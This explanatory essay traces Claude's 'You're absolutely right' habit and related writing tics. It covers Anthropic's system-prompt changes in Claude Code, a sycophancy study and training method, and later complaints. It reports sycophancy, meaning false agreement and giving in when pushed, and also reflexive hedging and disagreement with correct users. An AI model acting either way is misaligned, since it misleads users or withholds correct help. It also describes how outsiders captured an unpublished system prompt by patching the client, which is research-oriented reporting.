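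The phrase turned up in music again. *Poetry × Post-Hardcore* sets a song called "You're Absolutely Right" beside Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The song's narrator opens something at two in the morning because the apartment is too quiet, and types to see if anything will answer. Poe's raven is a good match for a chatbot with a catchphrase because it answers "Nevermore" to whatever the poem's narrator asks.

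By 2026 users were noticing other habits in Claude's writing. *Anthropic's Claude* describes the stock terms that anyone planning software with Claude Code starts to hear, and how amusing it is to find them in blog posts supposedly written by a person. The writer wasn't sure whether leaving the terms in was dishonest, or whether removing them would have been more honest. Some people called the style "Claudish". They complained about "honest caveat" and "smoking gun", sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y", and dense half-sentences full of jargon.

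Louis Abraham tried to measure this sameness in pull requests, the proposals programmers submit on GitHub to change a project's code. He sorted the descriptions of pull requests into eight styles by their wording, without choosing telltale phrases beforehand. One style grew from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, summarised the results and took this growth as a sign of how repetitive Claude is.

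Unlike yoavf's counter, this method could pick up habits that nobody had thought to joke about. But the increase doesn't show that Claude became more repetitive, because the same thing would happen if its writing stayed the same and more programmers let it describe their work. Gruber also worried about Anthropic's plan to watermark Claude's text by hiding a statistical signal in its choice of words. Google acknowledges in its paper on the technique that watermarking makes different answers to the same request somewhat more alike.

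None of these newer habits involves telling users they're right. On 20 August 2026, The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, reported that the loudest complaint on two Reddit forums for Claude users was that developers couldn't read what the Opus 5 model wrote. A week later, the newsletter led with a rant, upvoted about 900 times, about the same model's habit of turning two sentences into an essay.

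## What Anthropic said and changed

Anthropic said little in public about the phrase while the joke was spreading. On 30 July 2025 its @claudeai account on X joined in by posting "You're absolutely right." A Hacker News user, rahidz, said that this was the account's first post and took it as a sign that the company knew about the habit. That seems right, since the choice of words is hard to explain otherwise. But users couldn't tell from the post whether Anthropic considered the phrase a fault or meant to fix it. When The Register covered the bug report two weeks later, Anthropic didn't immediately respond to its request for comment.

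The company's clearest response came that October, in Claude Code's system prompt, which it doesn't publish.

### The app's prompt and Claude Code's

Anthropic was already trying to stop Claude from flattering people two months before Leibrand's bug report. When it released Claude 4 in May 2025, it added an instruction to the Claude app's system prompt. As O'Reilly quotes it, Claude should never start a response by calling a question, idea or observation "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent" and so on. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggested reading such prompts as a list of what the model did before someone told it not to. If so, Anthropic knew by May that Claude tended to open with a compliment.

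The instruction may also not have affected Claude Code. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the page where the company publishes these instructions, covers the Claude website and mobile apps but not the API, through which other programs use Claude. Claude Code has its own prompt. Even in the app, a model following the instruction literally could still say "You're absolutely right!", because the phrase agrees with the user without calling anything good or fascinating.

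In September 2026, Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, regretted that Anthropic still wasn't publishing Claude Code's prompt. Outsiders can read it anyway, because the program runs on the user's computer and has to send the prompt to Anthropic's servers. Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, described altering the function that Claude Code uses to send requests so that it also saved a copy of each one. He then downloaded old versions, removed the check that makes an outdated version quit, had each one send the word "hello", and compared the requests. These copies are much better evidence of the prompt than Claude's own description of it, because a model can generate a false one.

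*Claude Code Output Style Diff* includes a capture of what Claude Code version 1.0.83 was sending in mid-August 2025, when the bug report was being widely discussed on Hacker News. The instructions on tone were mostly about length: fewer than four lines, no unnecessary preamble, and "One word answers are best". In one example, the user types "2 + 2" and Claude replies "4".

The prompt arguably already ruled out "You're absolutely right!", since the phrase is preamble, but users were constantly complaining about it at the time. Other verbal habits have been just as hard to stop with instructions. Zechner found that Anthropic had put an instruction to avoid emojis in both the main prompt and the instructions for editing and writing files, and he reported that this "Doesn't always work, but it's getting better". On Hacker News, astrange complained that GPT-5 ended every response by offering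 to do something else, even after being told not to. Another user found this odd, because OpenAI's leaked system prompt contained the same instruction.

### Anthropic names the phrase

Claude Code 2.0 came out on 29 September 2025 with a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared its prompt with the previous one and found it slightly shorter (169 lines instead of 188) and less bossy. "One word answers are best" had become "Brief answers are best", with a reminder to give complete information. The writer guessed that Anthropic had dropped some rules because it had trained the new model to behave that way without them. O'Reilly made a similar guess about the app, where the Claude 4 prompt no longer included fixes written for Claude 3.7. If they are right, Anthropic uses the system prompt to correct a model's faults until it can train the next model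 not to have them.

Anthropic had presented Sonnet 4.5 as less sycophantic than earlier models, but it later expanded Claude Code's instructions about sycophancy. By version 2.0.14, released on 10 October, the system prompt had a section headed "Professional objectivity", preserved in *Claude Code System Prompt for v2.0.14 (Vanilla&gt;Output Style)*. Anthropic wrote there that "objective guidance and respectful correction are more valuable than false agreement". It told Claude to put technical accuracy ahead of validating the user's beliefs, leave out unnecessary praise, disagree when necessary and, when unsure, investigate before confirming what the user thought.

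That addresses the serious part of the complaints, Claude's agreement with users who were wrong. It doesn't mention the phrase, and Claude could follow nearly all of it while still telling a user who had found a real bug that they were absolutely right.

Anthropic dealt with the wording a little later. Outsiders who track changes to the prompt found that version 2.0.28 added a warning against "over-the-top validation or excessive praise". *Claude Code System Prompt*, a full capture from 9 December 2025, includes the whole sentence, which gives "You're absolutely right" as an example of what to avoid.

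This is the only change we can tie to the 2025 complaints with much confidence, because the sentence quotes the phrase users were complaining about. It's also one of the remedies Leibrand had suggested, though it's harder to say whether his bug report prompted it. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code too, and the company has described reading transcripts of their sessions to find problems with the prompt, so they would have seen the phrase even without the complaints on GitHub.

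Anthropic didn't announce the change, at least not in the release notes, where users would look for it. The notes for version 2.0.28, which Anthropic dates to 27 October 2025, list new features for subagents (helpers to which Claude can delegate part of a job), a spending limit and some bug fixes, but nothing about praise. Anthropic does sometimes mention the system prompt in its release notes, as on 8 October, when it reported that the prompt had shrunk by 1,400 tokens. Later notes often give the number of the bug report behind a fix, but those from October 2025 don't, so we can infer little from the absence of Leibrand's report number.

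The timing suggests that training alone hadn't got rid of the phrase. Four weeks after releasing a supposedly less sycophantic model, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude Code not to say "You're absolutely right", and the December capture comes from a session running Sonnet 4.5. But the instruction may have been meant for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic had added to Claude Code on 15 October, or it may just have been a precaution.

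These instructions didn't apply to everyone who used Claude for programming. Claude Code lets users replace its usual manner with a custom "output style", and in version 2.0.14 doing so removed the whole "Professional objectivity" section. A user who wrote a style to make Claude more playful, for example, would also have deleted Anthropic's request for honest disagreement, probably without knowing it existed. People who used Claude through Cursor wouldn't have had the section either, because it was part of Claude Code's prompt.

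Nor is there a good before-and-after count to show whether the new sentence worked, since yoavf's counter leaves out the number of replies.

### Training and measurement

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. The *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 covers, among other things, tests of honesty and of the model's behaviour in extreme scenarios. Anthropic published its most detailed account of sycophancy in ordinary use the following spring, and it was not about programming.

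Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the source of the figures Willison quoted, which showed that sycophancy was most common when people asked about spirituality or relationships. The researchers started with a million conversations on the Claude website from March and April 2026. Keeping only one per user left about 639,000, and in roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

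The finding closest to the programmers' complaints is that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those in which the user didn't. This doesn't prove that objecting causes Claude to give in, because people pushed back more often about relationships (21% of conversations, against an average of 15% in other areas), where Claude was more sycophantic anyway. But relationships made up only 12% of the conversations, and by a rough calculation their larger share among the disputed ones accounts for only about one of the nine percentage points.

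Anthropic suggested that Claude has difficulty staying neutral because its training makes it helpful and empathetic, and because it gets only one side of the story. The second reason applies less to code, because Claude Code can open the file and run the tests, whereas Claude can't check a user's account of a relationship. The rate for programming could well be lower than 18%, but this study can't be used to estimate it.

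The researchers used what they had learned to train the next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. They identified how people had pushed Claude into sycophancy, such as by criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They then made up relationship problems that followed the same patterns. Claude wrote two responses to each problem, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

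In this part of the training, people do not choose the answer they prefer. This matters because Sharma and colleagues had found that people's choices mildly favoured agreement. A grader that follows written principles should favour agreement less. But the grader is itself a version of Claude, and its own training may have given it some of the same preference.

To see whether the new models had improved, the researchers collected real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. They gave each new model the beginning of each conversation as though it had written Claude's side itself, a technique called prefilling, and graded what it wrote next. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Both new models also did better on other kinds of guidance, although the made-up problems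 had all been about relationships.

One example closely resembles what programmers had described. A user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an opinion, then changed it when the user objected. Opus 4.7 explained that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic said it used prefilling because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so a sycophantic beginning makes it harder to change direction, "a bit like steering a ship that's already moving". This is close to the steering hypothesis, which holds that opening with "You're absolutely right!" makes Claude more likely to abandon its own approach. It's only weak support for that hypothesis, because Anthropic was talking about whole conversations, not a three-word opener, and it didn't report how the same models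 behave without the sycophantic beginning.

The halving may also overstate the improvement if some of the collected failures were Opus 4.6's own, because the test would then include cases that model had already failed. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since many things change between one model and the next. It didn't present any of this as a response to the complaints about Claude Code. The study was about users' wellbeing, and we can say only that it came after the complaints.

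For programming, the six-reply test of Claude Code described earlier is more relevant, small as it is.

### Later complaints, in both directions

Users kept complaining that Claude agreed too readily, particularly in long conversations, and in May 2026 some complained about a newer model, Opus 4.8. These complaints don't contradict Anthropic's results. Even if Claude is sycophantic half as often as before, a product with this many users will still produce many bad examples, and people don't post about the times it sensibly disagreed with them.

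Users see only Claude's replies, so it's also hard for them to work out what has changed. One user in an online discussion suspected that Claude had become more sycophantic because of a feature that lets it look through past chats. Another was surprised, because as far as they knew Claude only did so when asked. The first user conceded that their sample was small, and added that someone who had turned the feature off had noticed the sycophancy too. The cause might be the model, the system prompt, a new feature, or a run of conversations in which Claude had more to agree with.

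Others had the opposite complaint. Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, objected to newer models that hedge or disagree by reflex, and the same objection appeared in a LessWrong post in November 2026. This would be a natural side effect of training against sycophancy, and Anthropic's stress test wouldn't detect it. An earlier Claude had been too agreeable in every conversation in that test, so a model that had become contrary would do well. Detecting the problem would require a second set of conversations, in which the user's objection is correct, and a count of how often Claude wrongly refuses to concede. That second set would be especially important for programmers, since many of their objections in 2025 were correct.

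Accumulated instructions might have the same effect. Anyone who added rules against agreement to CLAUDE.md in the summer of 2025 and left them there has since been sending them to Claude along with whatever Anthropic's own prompt says on the subject. Rules that only balanced out an agreeable model could make a firmer one tiresome. I know of no test of this, but Anthropic has found related problems elsewhere in the prompt.

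In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Anthropic reported that it had been "overconstraining Claude Code". Staff who read transcripts of their own sessions found requests with conflicting instructions, such as to leave documentation as appropriate and not to add comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder. Anthropic concluded that it could delete many of the constraints.

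Anthropic deleted most of Claude Code's system prompt. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar, a member of the company's technical staff, explained that its newest models "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them. Anthropic now prefers to steer these models with context instead of hard rules like "do not do this". The sentence about "You're absolutely right" was such a rule and came with an example, so the December 2025 capture is no longer a reliable guide to the instructions Claude Code gives the model. Anthropic also recommends that users trim their own instructions, and Claude Code now has a /doctor command that helps them shorten CLAUDE.md.
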